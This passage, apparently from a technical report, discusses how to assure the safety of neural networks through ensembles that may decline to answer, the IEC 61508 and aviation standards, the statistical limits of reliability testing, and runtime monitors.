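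### Declining to answer

When an ensemble's members disagree, which can also indicate a possible error, the system can withhold its answer and pass the decision to a person or a simpler system. This can be useful even if the members do not fail independently, but engineers still have to measure how often the members agree on a wrong answer.

The results for the 100 versions of BERT imply that an ensemble of all 100 that answered only when every network agreed would have answered at most 72% of the ordinary test examples. At most 7.5% of those answers would have been wrong, compared with 16% for a typical single network.

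Agreement gives no such protection when the members share a shortcut. Every network nearly always got the passive sentences in the harder test wrong, and any two networks agreed on the wrong answer for these sentences at least 92% of the time.

Members trained differently are more useful for detecting errors. The figures from Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues imply that the base model and ALIGN were both wrong on 12.5% of the photographs. If the base model's restarted copy was as accurate as the original, the copy and the original were both wrong on about 19%. These percentages are upper limits on the undetected errors, because two models that are both wrong may still give different answers.

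Instead of relying on disagreement, engineers can train extra networks to predict when a member will be wrong. Aldomà, Brando and colleagues, in *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles*, tested such a system on 12,630 photographs of German road signs. It has three classifiers, each with a second network that estimates whether that classifier will be right:

1. If the estimate for the first classifier is above 0.9, the system uses its answer.
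2. Otherwise the system passes the image to the second classifier, which the team trained on images that the first had to pass on, and then in the same way to the third.
3. If none of the three estimates is high enough, the system declines to answer.

| System | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier, always answers | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| First classifier, may decline | 52.7% | 5.5% | 41.7% |
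| All three classifiers, may decline | 64.1% | 7.9% | 28.0% |
| All three classifiers, must answer | 67.3% | 32.7% | 0% |

The full system made far fewer errors than the first classifier did when that classifier had to answer every time. But the second row shows that most of this reduction came from allowing the system to decline to answer, which a single classifier could also do. The other two classifiers made the system more useful by adding 1,436 right answers, but they also added 303 wrong ones.

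Declining also loses some correct answers. The first classifier would have been right on 937 (about 27%) of the 3,533 images that the full system declined. The system was wrong on 11% of the images it did answer, which is still high for a safety-related task. Aldomà and colleagues used small networks and point out that engineers could replace them with more accurate ones.

Whether an ensemble can safely decline to answer depends on the machine that uses it. A railway signal can turn red, and an engine monitor can alert an engineer, but an aircraft about to land needs another way to find the runway. Engineers therefore have to test how often the ensemble declines, as well as how often it is wrong, and show that the rest of the system can handle those cases.

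### What safety standards ask for

IEC 61508 is a general international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems. It sets four increasingly strict safety integrity levels. For systems that operate continuously, the lowest level requires less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and the highest requires less than one per 100 million hours.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the 2010 edition of the standard recommends probabilistic testing, and highly recommends it for validating software at the highest level. The standard also notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. An annex on existing software lists how many hours or uses without failure would support each level, but the annex is only informative, so it sets no requirements.

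At 99% confidence, the 3 in 3/t becomes 4.6. The lowest level would then need about 460,000 failure-free hours, or 53 years on one machine, and the highest about 460 million hours. Bishop likewise notes in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems* that testing can set an upper bound on the rate of dangerous failures, but in practice the bound is not low enough for systems such as aircraft electronics.

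Neural networks fit poorly into standards of this kind. The Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, explains why in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024). Safety arguments traditionally rely on showing that a system behaves deterministically and that this behaviour is safe in every function. The methods for building AI also differ greatly from those that conventional standards recommend. The institution concludes that engineers need alternative safety arguments and that there are no generally agreed norms for good practice yet.

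Its guidance is meant to accompany IEC 61508, not replace it. It organises the alternative argument around ten topics, including hazard analysis, data, verification, the behaviour of the algorithm and maintenance. It advises caution where the consequences could be severe and the risks are uncertain, and states that a system must be used only in the conditions for which it has been validated. It also warns that following the guidance may not be enough to comply with the law.

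Aviation has a similar difficulty. *AFE 87* (2020) reports on a project by the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute, with members from Airbus, Boeing, NASA, the US Federal Aviation Administration and other organisations. Existing aviation processes require engineers to specify a system's behaviour explicitly and trace each requirement to the design, for example to lines of source code. Engineers cannot do this for a network that learns its behaviour from data. The project found a large literature on machine learning but little research on how to assure its safety.

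Forsberg and colleagues report that SAE and EUROCAE, which develop aviation standards, both set up groups on AI in 2019. They also describe a proposal that the European aviation safety agency published with the company Daedalean for a "W-shaped" development process. This process treats the training, validation and test data as part of the design, so engineers have to check the data as carefully as the rest of the system.

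### Is white-box evidence necessary?

Kurd and Kelly want both analysis and tests, the two kinds of safety argument in a 1996 British defence standard. They also prefer evidence about the product to evidence that its developers followed a good process. Such a standard is demanding for neural networks. Hessami and Sutherland wrote in 2019 that proving such systems acceptably safe was "considered impossible in the current state of the art".

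Littlewood and Strigini's calculations support part of this position. If a feasible test adds so little confidence, most of the confidence in a very reliable system has to come from elsewhere, and analysing the network is one possible source. However, Littlewood and Strigini warn that proofs can contain mistakes, and that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, which may not match reality.

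Forsberg and colleagues argue that engineers can in practice describe a network's function only statistically, because there are too many possible inputs to test them all. The number of possible colour images of 512 by 512 pixels, for example, has about 1.9 million digits. The researchers therefore propose detailed requirements for the data and several monitors, each of which looks for a particular problem, such as an unfamiliar input or a missed object. Even so, they expect a real safety-critical system of this kind to be extremely difficult to build, and would attempt it only for the most valuable uses.

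AVSI also recommends managing the data carefully, checking the system at each stage of development and monitoring it in use. It expects the first networks in commercial aircraft to stop learning before they enter service. In 1997, Sharkey and Sharkey proposed restricting networks to a subsidiary role, such as monitoring one component, instead of letting them control the whole system.

Good data and careful development are mostly evidence about the development process. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a process has produced an acceptable system n times out of n, and engineers had no other reason to trust it, the chance that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next system will not be acceptable. The calculation assumes that the new project is similar to the earlier ones, and nobody has a reliable way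 to measure that similarity.

Adding a monitor makes a system safer, because the system then fails only if the network is wrong and the monitor misses the error. But testing the monitor separately does not produce stronger evidence than testing the whole system. Suppose a network is wrong on 1% of inputs. In a test of 100,000 inputs, it makes 1,000 errors and the monitor catches them all. The limit on the share of errors the monitor misses is then 3/1,000, or 0.3%, and the limit for the whole system is 1% of 0.3%, or 3 in 100,000. Engineers would get the same limit by treating the network and monitor as one system that passed 100,000 tests.

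The evidence is stronger if engineers can show by analysis that the monitor stops a whole class of dangerous outputs. They can show this for a simple program that prevents a control surface from moving too far. AVSI also requires the monitor to detect and stop the dangerous behaviour quickly enough. But a monitor that checks whether the object in a picture is really a runway must solve the same problem as the network, and engineers may need another neural network to do it.

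Restricting a network's use can reduce the evidence it needs. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons make enough mistakes that a moderately reliable robot could often reduce the risk. If an engineer will review each warning from an engine monitor, and an error rate of 1% is acceptable, 299 representative examples without a failure are enough to support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the monitor's error rate is within that limit.
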